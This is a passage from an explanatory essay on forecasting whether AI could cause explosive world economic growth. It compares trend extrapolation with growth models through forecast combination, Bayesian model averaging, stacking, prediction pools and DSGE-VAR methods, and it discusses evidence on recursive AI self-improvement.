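The capital share test gives the earliest date. Growth in the simulation passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches 80%. The actual share was about 40% in 2015, and on its recent trend it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Davidson counted seven tests, as do other accounts of the paper. A forum discussion of the version that Nordhaus published in 2021, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, includes two signs missing from the 2017 table, a rapid fall in the price of capital goods and accelerating wages. Neither sign had appeared in the economy. The participants drew different conclusions. One said that economic arguments of this sort would leave him with a probability below 50% for a singularity by 2100, though still a meaningful one. Another thought Nordhaus's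 own probability was below 10%. Nordhaus's tests can't settle the probability because they give only a direction and a rough date.

Nordhaus meant the tests to be updated as new data arrive, and anyone can do this. The data series in the 2017 version end between 2012 and 2015, so they predate the current generation of AI systems.

### Does the method rule out a break in advance?

Critics say that this kind of forecast gives explosive growth a low probability by assumption rather than from the data. Müller and Watson's method assumes that the average, spread and persistence of growth stay the same over time, and a structural break is by definition a change in one of these.

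Defenders of the trend can partly answer by pointing to the model, which allows growth to stay above or below average for generations, and Müller and colleagues claim only that the past century is a useful starting point. A better answer is that the institute also interviewed experts, because a panel of the US National Academies had warned that history alone could not capture the uncertainty over centuries. Some experts gave wide ranges because they included events that have never happened. The experts most often cited rapid technological progress as the reason for high growth, but they still thought sustained growth above 4% highly unlikely.

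This is real evidence, since nothing in the interviews stopped an expert from naming 10%. It has limits, though. Rennert and colleagues left out one of the ten experts because his or her answers included the end of civilisation, which they considered outside the scope of the survey. They had a practical reason, as US policy analysis does not plan for that case, but it means the final distribution omits an extreme that one participant took seriously. The interviews also took place in 2019 and 2020, and nobody asked what would happen if machines could do most human work. (A 2026 survey of economists did ask for growth forecasts under separate AI scenarios.)

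Another answer, based on Nordhaus's tests, is that a break should give some warning. This works best if AI spreads over decades, as information capital does in his model. It works less well if most of the effect comes only once AI can replace workers across nearly all tasks, because the capital share could then look ordinary until shortly before growth took off.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and computing pioneer, predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, and that productivity would keep rising without any great acceleration. He was right about productivity, but Nordhaus objects that the two predictions are inconsistent, because machines with that ability should make productivity accelerate greatly. The trend has held since 1965 while computers could not do everything a person can, so its record doesn't show whether it would continue if they could.

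## Simple averages as insurance against a break in the economy

A forecast that extends the modern trend will do badly if the economy breaks away from it. The simplest protection is to average the trend fit and the growth model with equal weights, without deciding which is right. Equal weights have an excellent record in other kinds of forecasting. *Forecast combinations*, a review, describes three examples. In 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses in a competition to guess an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. In a 1982 contest on 1,001 data series, the simple average beat the individual forecasting models. In a more recent contest, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series against far more complicated methods.

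The usual advice is to combine several forecasts instead of choosing one, and to be wary of complicated weights. The forecasts should each be reasonably accurate and differ from one another, ideally with some too high and some too low so that their errors cancel. This rarely happens because forecasters tend to use overlapping data and similar methods, though a trend fit and a growth model with AI workers do at least differ from each other.

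### The best weight for two forecasts

The case for unequal weights goes back to *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). The paper combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to decide its weight. The combination could have a lower mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) than either set alone.

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Call the errors *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their variances σ₁² and σ₂². For an unbiased forecast the variance is the mean squared error, and its square root is the standard deviation. The covariance σ₁₂ is positive if the two forecasts tend to err in the same direction. With weight *w* on forecast 1 and 1 − *w* on forecast 2, the combined error is *w* × *e*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *e*₂, and its variance is

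*w*²σ₁² + (1 − *w*)²σ₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)σ₁₂.

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Differentiating with respect to *w* and setting the result to zero gives

2*w*σ₁² − 2(1 − *w*)σ₂² + 2(1 − 2*w*)σ₁₂ = 0,

and solving for *w* gives

*w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their variances are 1 and 4, and the weights that minimize the combined variance are 4/5 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2. The combined variance is then 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, compared with 1 for the first forecast alone. Equal weights give 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than using only the first forecast. In this example, a forecast with twice the typical error still deserves a small weight, but not as much as half.

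If the errors are uncorrelated, the simple average always beats the worse forecast, but it beats the better one only if the worse forecast's error variance is less than three times the better one's. Correlation between the errors makes averaging less useful. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives forecast 2 no weight, and at higher correlations its weight is negative.

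The 1969 paper also has an example close to the subject of growth, an output index for the British gas, electricity and water industries from 1948 to 1965. *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) recalculates it. One model assumes that output rises by the same amount every year, and the other assumes the same percentage. Each forecasts one year ahead, using only the data up to that point. Over 16 forecasts, the squared errors add up to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the percentage trend. A combination with weights of 0.16 on the straight line and 0.84 on the percentage trend lowers the total to 78.8, while equal weights give about 110. Nobody could have chosen 0.16 at the time, because calculating it requires the errors from all 16 forecasts.

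The straight line's forecasts were too low on average and the percentage trend's were too high, which is why combining them helped. Hendry and Clements then corrected each year's forecasts for the model's average error up to that point. The percentage trend alone now scored 77.0, and giving any weight to the straight line made the result worse. If a forecaster knows why a model errs, fixing it can be better than averaging it with another. For example, someone who thinks a growth model predicts too much growth because it ignores regulation can add regulation to the model instead of averaging its forecast with a lower trend fit.

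### Why estimated weights often fail to win

In principle the best weights can't do worse than equal weights, since equal weights are one of the options. In practice, weights estimated from past errors often do worse. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that comes from Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. (They are the same Stock and Watson who later built the trend model with Müller.)

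Stock and Watson forecast output growth in seven developed countries from quarterly data for 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts based on a single predictor worked in some countries and periods and failed in others. On average they were worse than a benchmark that used only past output growth. Combinations often beat that benchmark, and the most successful ones, such as the plain mean, responded least to each predictor's recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain if the economy behaves the same way throughout, because recent success should then be a useful guide.

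*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the frequent success of simple averages over estimated optimal weights to estimation error. The formula for the optimal weights needs the true variances and covariance of the forecast errors, but a forecaster can only estimate these from a limited number of past errors. If two forecasts are equally good, the best weights are equal, but the estimated weight will miss 0.5 by chance, which makes the combined forecast a little worse. The simple average gets the weight right without estimating anything. The paper supports this explanation with a small simulation and a reanalysis of an earlier study by Stock and Watson.

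*Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) shows that, under conditions that favour estimation, choosing weights for *m* forecasts from *T* past observations raises the expected squared error by a fraction (*m* − 1)/*T*. With 40 observations, the increase is 2.5% for two forecasts and 22.5% for ten. Estimating weights is worthwhile only if the best weights improve on equal weights by more than this increase.

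Elliott and Liao took American professional forecasters' forecasts of US GDP from 1968 to 2019 and formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters with more than 40 periods in common. On new data, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate and their errors were positively correlated, so there was little to gain from weighting them differently. The gains can be large when one forecaster is much better than the others or when errors are negatively correlated.

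Other researchers think estimation error only partly explains the puzzle. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, trace it to fitting each model first and choosing the weights afterwards. Standard statistical tests then rarely detect a real difference between sets of weights. In one simulation the best weight on one of two models was 0.25, but with fewer than 1,000 observations the tests rejected equal weights less than half the time. Frazier and colleagues say the puzzle disappears when researchers estimate the models and weights together, and they show this for daily returns on American shares. Some reports that complicated weights are "no better" than equal ones may therefore mean only that there were too few data to show a difference.

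Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, question whether the simple average is as robust as people say. Published studies usually start with forecasts that experts have already screened, and researchers tend not to emphasise the simple average when it does badly. Qian and colleagues also distinguish combining to improve on every individual forecast from combining to match the best one without knowing in advance which it is. Only the second is possible when one forecast is already about as good as it can be. In their simplest example, one forecast uses the variable that drives the outcome and the other always predicts a constant. If that variable affects the outcome as much as random noise does, the simple average has a squared error about 25% larger than that of the better forecast.

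Long-run growth may be this second kind of case. If AI becomes able to replace workers, the growth model is probably much closer to the truth. Otherwise, the trend fit probably is. Averaging the two can then reduce the error from choosing the wrong model, but the average can't be more accurate than the right one.

### A break that one model misses

Hendry and Clements think breaks explain much of the success of simple averages. They consider an outcome that depends on two drivers, and two models that each include only one of them. If the average level of one driver jumps, the model without that driver misses the change, while the other model often responds too strongly. This happens because the two drivers used to move together, so the model's estimate of one driver's effect includes part of the other's. One forecast is then too low and the other too high, so their average can be closer to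 the truth than either.

They checked this with 50,000 simulated runs per case. In the runs below, the models were fitted to 20 observations, the drivers were strongly and positively correlated, and the weaker driver jumped by one standard deviation.

| Mean squared error | Model with the weaker driver | Model with the stronger driver | Equal weights | Estimated best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
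| No break | 1.20 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Weaker driver jumps | 2.52 | 1.64 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Estimated weights narrowly beat the simple average when there is no break, but narrowly lose to it when there is one. Hendry and Clements give a reason to expect this. A model that has not yet suffered a break looks accurate and earns a high weight, so the forecaster depends on it heavily when a break does affect it. If breaks keep affecting different models, the simple average can be more accurate than every one of them over the whole period.

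The protection depends on the models erring in opposite directions. When the drivers were negatively correlated, both models erred in the same direction after the jump, and the average's error (1.94) fell between those of the better model (1.64) and the worse one (2.54). If the break changes how the outcome responds to the drivers and comes after forecasters have published, all the models usually err in the same direction and averaging makes little difference.

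AI could cause a break that a simple average handles fairly well. If machines suddenly become able to do much more human work, the trend extrapolation will miss the change and its forecast will be too low. The growth model includes the change, but its forecast may be too high, for example because it ignores bottlenecks. The two errors would then partly cancel in the average. But growth could also change for a reason that neither model represents, such as a war that cuts off trade in computer chips. Both forecasts could then be too high, and averaging them wouldn't correct the error.

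### How likely a break must be before averaging pays

In this illustration with invented numbers, the trend fit forecasts GWP growth of 2% a year and the growth model forecasts 10%. Growth is 10% if a break happens, which has probability *q*, and 2% otherwise. A forecast's loss is its squared error in percentage points.

| Forecast | Cost without a break | Cost with a break | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
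| Trend fit, 2% | 0 | 64 | 64*q* |
| Average, 6% | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Growth model, 10% | 64 | 0 | 64(1 − *q*) |

The average beats the trend fit if 64*q* is more than 16, so *q* must exceed one quarter. It beats the growth model if *q* is below three quarters. Between those values it beats both. Like insurance, the average replaces the risk of losing 64 with a certain loss of 16.

The threshold is the same however far apart the forecasts are. If the growth model forecasts 30%, the trend fit's expected squared error is 784*q* and the average's is 196, so the average still does better only when *q* is above one quarter. A higher growth forecast therefore doesn't justify equal weights by itself.

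Equal weights protect a forecast against a break in the economy, but if a break is unlikely, a small weight on the growth model gives a lower expected loss. With weight *w* on the growth model and a probability *q* of a break, the expected loss is 64(*w*² − 2*qw* + *q*). This is lower than the trend fit's expected loss for any weight between zero and 2*q*, and lowest when *w* equals *q*. If a break has a probability of 5%, any positive weight below 10% improves on the trend alone. Even the best weight only reduces the expected loss from 3.2 to about 3.0, while equal weights raise it to 16. Equal weights are best only when a break has a probability of 50%, so a forecaster who thinks the probability is 5% should reject them.

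The result also depends on squaring the errors. If the loss were the absolute size of the error, the expected loss would be 8*q* for the trend fit, 8(1 − *q*) for the growth model and 4 for the average, so the average would never beat the better of the two. Averaging helps because squaring makes one miss of eight points twice as bad as two misses of four. Whether that weighting is right depends on what the forecast is for. For example, a government that has promised pensions for decades ahead may fear one very large error far more than several moderate ones.

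Errors in one direction may also matter more. If failing to expect an acceleration is three times as bad as wrongly expecting one, the average beats the trend fit once *q* exceeds one tenth. Someone who mainly worries about being unprepared for explosive growth can justify equal weights at a much lower probability of a break than someone who only wants an accurate number.

Averaging 2% with 10% protects only against faster growth. If growth slows, both forecasts are too high, so their errors don't cancel. Davidson gave a probability of about 40% to growth in income per person staying below 1.5%. If the illustration includes a 40% chance that growth is only 1%, and again weights errors in both directions equally, the average is the better forecast only when the probability of a break is above 30%. In the slowdown, the trend fit would miss by one percentage point and the average by five.

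### One long horizon and no scores

Nearly all the evidence for simple averages comes from forecasts that researchers could score many times. The American forecasters predict the next four quarters, and the 1982 contest used a thousand series. A forecast of explosive growth by 2100 covers one long horizon and has no past scores, so a forecaster can't estimate the variances in the formula for the best weight. (Some forecasters use the probabilities that each model gave to past data instead.)

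The lack of scored forecasts also weakens the best-known argument for equal weights. In ordinary forecasting, equal weights beat estimated weights largely because the estimates are noisy. A forecaster who gives the growth model a 20% weight by judgement has not estimated it from a short record of errors, so the success of equal weights elsewhere is no evidence that 50% would be better. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* describes equal weights as minimising estimation error while ignoring bias. When one forecast is 2% and another is 30%, bias is the larger problem, because at least one of them must be badly wrong.

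Forecasters who get frequent results can correct a combination as they go. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) finds that adding about half of the combined forecast's last error to the next one often materially improves forecasts of the main US economic indicators. The method could help with yearly growth forecasts if an acceleration started slowly, but it can't help someone who has to choose a single probability now for the rest of the century.

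Using equal weights also requires a reason to treat the forecasts alike. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a simple average treats forecasts "as if they were exchangeable", so that swapping their labels would make no difference. This assumption is reasonable for American professional forecasters, whose accuracy is similar, but harder to defend for a trend fitted to past output and a growth model of AI workers.

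The simple average also depends on how many forecasts of each kind go into it. One trend fit at 2% and one growth model at 10% average to 6%, but four trend fits at 2% and one growth model at 10% average to 3.6%. Qian and colleagues found that in ordinary forecasting, too, adding a redundant forecast can substantially change the accuracy of the simple average. Before weighting forecasts equally, a forecaster therefore has to judge which ones count as separate, and four trend fits that share most of their data hardly count as four.

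The common remedies of using the median or dropping outlying forecasts would do harm in this setting. Hendry and Clements suggest them because a single very bad forecast can spoil an average. But if nine forecasts are about 2% and one is 30%, either method removes the 30% forecast completely, along with the insurance against explosive growth.

The protection does carry over, and it is clearest when a forecaster averages probabilities instead of growth rates. With equal weights, the linear pool gives every outcome at least half the probability that either model gave it. This follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the models' track records. In the earlier illustration, the trend fit gave explosive growth a probability of 0.1%, the growth model 60% and the pool about 30%. The pool's probability was therefore about half the growth model's, whereas the trend fit's was one six-hundredth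 of it. The pool gave the absence of explosive growth a probability of about 70%, compared with 99.9% for the trend fit.

Putting a smaller weight on the growth model gives less protection if the economy breaks from its trend, but it also loses less accuracy if the trend continues. With 10% on the growth model, the pool gives any outcome at least a tenth of the growth model's probability and at least nine tenths of the trend fit's. A forecaster who thinks explosive growth very unlikely can therefore keep most of the trend forecast and still avoid giving explosive growth a probability near zero. But this protects only against outcomes to which at least one of the models gives a reasonable probability, so it doesn't help with a collapse in output that neither model allows for.

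## Letting past data set the weights

Equal weights don't reflect how well each model has described the economy so far. A forecaster with more than a century of growth figures may want to use them to set the weights, and the standard method is Bayesian model averaging. It requires each model to give a probability to every figure in the record, but not a list of scored past forecasts.

### Bayesian model averaging step by step

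The forecaster first gives each model a prior probability, the chance that it is the right one before anyone looks at the data. The next step is to work out how probable each model makes the growth that actually happened. Most models have parameters whose values nobody knows, such as the average growth rate. The probability of the data is therefore an average over the possible values, and each value counts according to how plausible the forecaster thought it beforehand. The weight of model *k* is then

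*w*ₖ = (prior of *k* × probability of the data under *k*) / (the same product summed over all models).

A linear pool then averages the models' forecasts using these weights. With two models, the ratio of the weights is the ratio of the priors multiplied by the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the first model divided by its probability under the second.

The probability a model gives to a whole record is the product of the probabilities it gave to each year's growth, given the years before. The log of each yearly probability is the model's log score for that year. Geweke and Amisano point out in *Prediction with Misspecified Models* that the difference between two models' total log scores is the log of the Bayes factor, so a small but steady lead in log score becomes a very large Bayes factor over a long record.

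Suppose a trend fit's log score is higher than a growth model's by an average of 0.05 a year. In a typical year, the trend fit gave the actual growth figure about 5% more probability than the growth model did. Over 120 years the lead adds up to 6, which multiplies the odds on the trend fit by *e*⁶, or about 403. Starting from equal priors, the trend fit has a weight of 73% after 20 years, 95% after 60 and 99.75% after 120. If a forecaster started with only 1% on the trend fit, its weight after 120 years would still be about 80%.

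In the earlier illustration, equal weights gave explosive growth a probability of about 30%. With the new weights it is about 0.25%.

The lead could easily come from something unrelated to AI. Two models with the same average forecast will differ by about 0.05 a year in log score if one gets the typical size of booms and recessions right and the other overstates it by 27%. That is a good reason to prefer the first model for forecasting next year's growth, but not to cut the probability of explosive growth in 2080 by a factor of 120.

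The weights also depend on how wide a prior each model uses, even when the width barely affects the forecasts. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1. A forecaster who doesn't know this might use a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10, or of 1,000. Both are practically flat over the range that matters, so the model's forecasts hardly change, but the wider prior divides the model's posterior probability by roughly 100. If this happened to the trend fit above, its Bayes factor would fall from 403 to 4 and its weight to 80%. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019), this sensitivity to priors does not vanish as the sample grows.

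### When none of the models is true

The formula assumes that one of the candidates is the true model. If none is, the weights still add up to one, and as data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging gives all the weight to the candidate closest to the truth.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a bell curve with mean 3.4 and eight candidate models with means from 1 to 8. The model with mean 3 misses by 0.4 and the model with mean 4 misses by 0.6, which gives the first an average lead of 0.1 in log likelihood per observation. After 100 observations, the typical odds are about 22,000 to one in its favour. The procedure ends up giving all the weight to the model with mean 3, which is false, and discarding the model with mean 4, which is nearly as good and errs in the opposite direction.

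An example from Geweke and Amisano is closer to the problem of explosive growth. Their first model predicts well most of the time but assigns a probability below 0.1% to a range of outcomes that occurs about 5% of the time. Their second model is worse overall but assigns that range a substantial probability. After 100 observations, Bayesian model averaging gives the second model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, while the mixture that predicts best gives it 9%. That mixture has an expected log score of −230, compared with −269 for the first model alone and −225 for the true distribution, so including the second model removes nearly all of the avoidable loss.

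### Scoring the mixture instead of the models

Bayesian model averaging scores each model separately. Stacking, the alternative that Yao and colleagues recommend, scores the mixture. It leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, records the probability each model gives to the missing observation, and repeats this for all *n* observations. It then chooses the weights that maximise the average log score of the pool, which for two models is

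(1/*n*) × Σ log[*w* × *p*₁(*y*ᵢ) + (1 − *w*) × *p*₂(*y*ᵢ)],

where *p*₁(*y*ᵢ) and *p*₂(*y*ᵢ) are the probabilities that the two models gave to observation *i* without having seen it. In the example with eight bell curves, stacking keeps a combination of models, and for all but very small samples it predicts better than Bayesian model averaging. It also copes with duplicates. Adding copies of the model with mean 4 raises that model's total weight in Bayesian model averaging and makes the forecast worse, whereas the stacked forecast stays the same apart from numerical noise.

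Leaving out a single year is awkward for a growth series, because a model predicting 1950 would already have been fitted to data from 1951. A prediction pool avoids this by using only forecasts made from earlier data. In *Optimal Prediction Pools* (2009 working paper, 2011 journal article), Geweke and Amisano choose the weights that would have given the pool the best log score up to the present. They also derive a test for whether a second model should get any weight alongside the first. For each past period, the test divides the probability the second model gave to the outcome by the probability the first model gave to it. If these ratios average more than one, the second model gets a positive weight. A model that did worse in most years can therefore still get some weight if it did much better in a few.

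They tried this on 7,324 days of returns on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, with six models. The best single model led the next by 19 points of log score, enough for Bayesian model averaging to give it nearly all the weight. The optimal pool gave positive weights to three models. The one with the smallest of these weights, in which the market switches between hidden states, contributed most. Removing it lowered the pool's score by 31 points, while removing the model with the largest weight lowered it by only 16. A growth model with a small weight could likewise matter more to the forecast than its weight suggests.

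Geweke and Amisano found the same pattern in forecasts of seven US economic series from 1966 to 2010. From the early 1970s onward, Bayesian model averaging gave essentially all the weight to one of three models. But the best pool kept several models, and their weights changed over time. Equal weights did almost as well as the best weights.

These results favour pooling over Bayesian model averaging for anyone who thinks every growth model is false in some respect, as most economists do. But the methods score models on many short-range forecasts, and the second model in the toy example got its 9% weight because the outcome it allowed for kept happening, whereas explosive growth has never happened. Stacking is also unstable in small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their method of approximating the left-out forecasts worked poorly with fewer than five observations per parameter, and Müller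 and colleagues estimate that the modern record contains about 16 independent observations of slow growth.

### A mechanism that has been switched off

Model averaging has worked well on questions about growth that the data can answer. Steel describes a long debate over whether geography, trade or institutions explain why some countries grow richer than others. Some studies found that only institutions mattered and others that trade was dominant, but each considered few models. Studies that averaged over many models found that all three were important. They could estimate these effects because their data included countries with good and bad institutions, and countries that traded a lot or a little. There are no comparable data on AI systems that can do every job, because no country has them yet.

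Suppose two models agree about everything except what happens once machines can replace workers. In one, growth then accelerates; in the other, it continues as before. If the mechanism has been dormant since 1900, both models give every year since then the same probability. Call the probability of the whole record *L* and the prior on the first model *q*. Its weight after 120 years of data is

*q* × *L* / [*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *L*] = *q*.

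When two models have always given the same probabilities, a forecaster who starts with 20% weight on one of them ends with 20%, however long the record. Stacking and prediction pools don't help, because every weight produces the same score and so none is best. Geweke and Amisano set this case aside in their proofs as the only realistic exception to a unique best weight, but it may be the central case in forecasting the effects of AI.

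The equality holds only if the mechanism was inactive and the models agree about everything else. Other growth models do make predictions about the past century, so the data can count against them. The table uses invented numbers and starts each of four versions at a weight of 20%.

| What the growth model says about the years since 1900 | Weight after the data |
|---|---|
| Nothing different until AI can replace workers | 20% |
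| An explosion could have begun in any year since 2020, with a 1% chance each year | 19% |
| An explosion could have begun in any year since 1900, with a 1% chance each year | 7% |
| The old acceleration never stopped, and growth should now be 7% a year | practically 0% |

(The last row assumes that growth has actually been about 3%, with yearly fluctuations of two points around either forecast. Ten such years are enough to produce a Bayes factor of several hundred million.)

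Trend forecasters are therefore right that modern data count heavily against some models with explosive growth, including simple extrapolations of the ancient record. That result does not carry over to a model in which the feedback loop stopped around 1880 and AI workers restart it. The third row of the table gives the best statistical argument for a sceptic, but it depends on the chance of an explosion having been as high in 1920 as it is now, which few people who worry about advanced AI believe.

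### Data from before 1900

Older data do distinguish between the models. Extrapolating constant 3% growth backwards from 1900 implies that the world economy was about 2.6 million times smaller in 1400 than in 1900. A model with the feedback loop that Davidson describes produces the slow early growth and later acceleration.

Bayesian model averaging can compare models only on data to which all of them assign a probability. A trend model that covers only the period since 1900 assigns none to growth in 1400, so a trend forecaster can decline a comparison on the older record. To use that record, the forecaster has to add a model of earlier growth, such as slow growth followed by a one-off industrial revolution. That model also fits the broad shape of the record, and the figures for early centuries are too poor to count strongly against it.

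The feedback loop in the older data ran through human population, so the growth modeller also has to judge whether AI workers would restart it, which can't be settled from the growth record. Suppose the data before 1900 favour the loop by ten to one and the growth model starts with a weight of 20%. If the forecaster is sure that the same loop would apply to AI, the weight rises to 71%. If the forecaster gives that only a 10% chance, the effective Bayes factor is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the weight rises to 32%.

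### Observations that could move the weights

New evidence multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Improvements in AI systems change the weights little by themselves, because a trend forecaster who expects bottlenecks may also expect AI to become very capable. Evidence about how AI capability affects output is more useful. Suppose some early sign had a 40% chance of appearing by 2032 under the growth model and a 10% chance under the trend fit. If the growth model's weight were 20%, seeing the sign would raise it to 50%, and not seeing it by then would lower it to about 14%.

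Fast growth in a heavily automated sector is not enough to cast doubt on the trend, as computing has shown. A sector that grew very fast and also kept its share of total spending would be much harder to reconcile with it. The pace of automation could also be evidence against the trend, especially if AI took over the last few tasks in a job as easily as the first ones. The evidence so far is thin. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to add 0.8% to output over the next three, which easily fits either kind of model.

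The most detailed attempt to measure a feedback loop concerns AI research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and eight other economists, asks whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no increase in human researchers or computing power. The paper multiplies three numbers:

- The percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The paper takes this to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
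- The gain in AI capability when algorithms improve by 1%. This is about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- The extra research effort that one more point of capability provides.

If each point adds 15% to research effort, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to another 1%, and above 15% progress accelerates. Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the current figure at about 9%. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported becoming four times as productive with its models over a period in which its best model gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% a point. Reaching 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain. At 9%, a 1% improvement leads to only about 0.6% more, so the effect fades out.

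They call this a rough calculation, and changing its inputs can easily move the result in either direction. The fourfold gain is the engineers' self-report, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate. But the paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. In that case, with effort still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the current loop would already be strong enough. In a METR (2026) note, two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

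There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger. In April 2026 an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. AI companies could settle much of the remaining uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. No public figures exist for research spending on running AI systems.

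Even a measured value above 15% would change the weights on GWP forecasts less than it might seem. The paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising software, from broad ones that raise output across the economy. Algorithms could improve ever faster while medicine and construction hardly changed, because results in those fields are harder to check and data are scarcer. A trend forecaster could accept that outcome and still extrapolate the trend. The growth model would gain much more weight if output then accelerated in sectors largely unrelated to software.

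## Building one model that holds both trend and mechanism

Model averaging, stacking and prediction pools keep the trend fit and the growth model separate and combine only their forecasts. Another approach is to build a single model in which past data and theory shape the same equations. Macroeconomists have done this since the 1990s to forecast growth, inflation and interest rates. Unlike averaging two finished forecasts, this lets them use theory to fill gaps where the data are thin and use data to correct the theory where it is wrong.

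### Adding artificial data to real data

One kind of model macroeconomists use, the vector autoregression (VAR), is purely statistical. It predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them and doesn't explain why they move together. If it uses the last four quarters of output growth, inflation and the interest rate, each of its three equations has 13 coefficients, one for each variable in each quarter plus a constant. Twenty years of data contain only 80 quarters, so the estimates are noisy.

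In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, households decide how much to work and spend, firms set prices and hire workers, and a central bank sets the interest rate by a rule. Random shocks to technology, government spending and interest rates disturb the economy, and the model calculates how they all respond. The version described here has only 13 parameters, compared with 39 coefficients in the VAR, so it needs less data. But it can only produce patterns that follow from its assumptions, some of which are false.

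Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, combine the two. They wanted theory to be useful for forecasting, and they note in *How Good Is What You've Got?* that many policymakers doubted it could be. In outline, the method has three steps:

1. Simulate data from the DSGE model.
2. Add the simulated observations to the real ones.
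3. Fit the VAR to the enlarged sample.

The ratio of artificial to real observations is λ (lambda), so theory's share of the sample is λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 0.5, a forecaster with 80 real quarters adds 40 artificial ones, and one third of the 120 observations come from theory. A λ of zero gives the plain VAR. As λ grows without limit, the VAR's coefficients approach the values that the DSGE model implies.

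Suppose, as an illustration, that the DSGE model implies a coefficient of 0.2 between growth in one quarter and growth in the next, while the real data alone give 0.5. If growth varies equally in both samples, the estimate with λ = 0.5 is

1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Del Negro and Schorfheide calculate the averages and covariances that the DSGE model implies and add those instead of randomly drawn data, which would make the forecast depend partly on chance. They also treat the DSGE model's own parameters as uncertain and use the real data to favour the values that bring the theory closest to the record, so the data correct the theory as well as the VAR.

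To choose λ, they calculate how probable the real data are under a range of values, the same quantity that sets the weights in Bayesian model averaging. If the theory is badly wrong, adding a lot of artificial data makes the real data less probable, so they choose a small λ. The best value was usually about 0.6, which makes the artificial data 37.5% of the combined sample. But values between 0.5 and 2 fitted about equally well, so the data only narrow theory's share to between a third and two thirds.

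### How well the combination forecast

Del Negro and Schorfheide tested the combination on 90 forecast dates between 1975 and 1997. At each date they used only the previous 80 quarters of data and chose λ again. They compared it with a plain VAR and with a VAR that uses the "Minnesota prior". This prior is a popular statistical rule that pulls each variable towards a random walk, in which the best forecast of the next value is the current one. The table gives the reduction in root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a forecast error.

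| Quarters ahead | Output growth: against plain VAR | Against Minnesota | Inflation: against plain VAR | Against Minnesota | Interest rate: against plain VAR | Against Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 8% | 2% | 7% | −8% |
| 4 | 15% | 6% | 9% | 5% | 5% | −2% |
| 8 | 12% | 4% | 11% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| 16 | 19% | 22% | 13% | 10% | 6% | 2% |

The combination beat the plain VAR in every comparison. It did better than the Minnesota prior on growth and inflation, especially at long horizons, but mostly a little worse on interest rates. Del Negro and Schorfheide report no tests of whether the gains could be due to chance, and they say the results are specific to their model and their VAR.

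Overall accuracy was about the same for any λ between 0.5 and 5 and fell sharply as λ approached infinity, so a mixture beat both theory alone and data alone. This is a stronger result than a successful average of two forecasts because the forecasters chose the mixture before they knew the errors.

The best λ also tended to be larger for longer horizons. A forecast 16 quarters ahead in effect applies the VAR's coefficients 16 times, which magnifies small errors in them. With a single coefficient, about 19% of today's deviation from average remains after 16 quarters if the coefficient is 0.90, and 44% if it is 0.95. Adding artificial observations based on the theory makes the estimates steadier, but with more than two for each real observation, the theory's own errors generally outweighed the benefit.

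Sims (2016), in *Making Macro Models Behave Reasonably*, extends the method so that a forecaster can trust the theory more about the long run than about the short run. This seems suited to forecasting growth to 2100, and it resembles Davidson's view that a longer horizon should shift weight away from the modern trend. But the longest horizon in the 1975–1997 test was four years, and the DSGE model in that test assumes that the economy always returns to a constant rate of growth. A forecaster who trusted that model about the long run would get the modern trend back, so the method can account for AI only if it uses a theory that does.

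### Weights that moved in 2008

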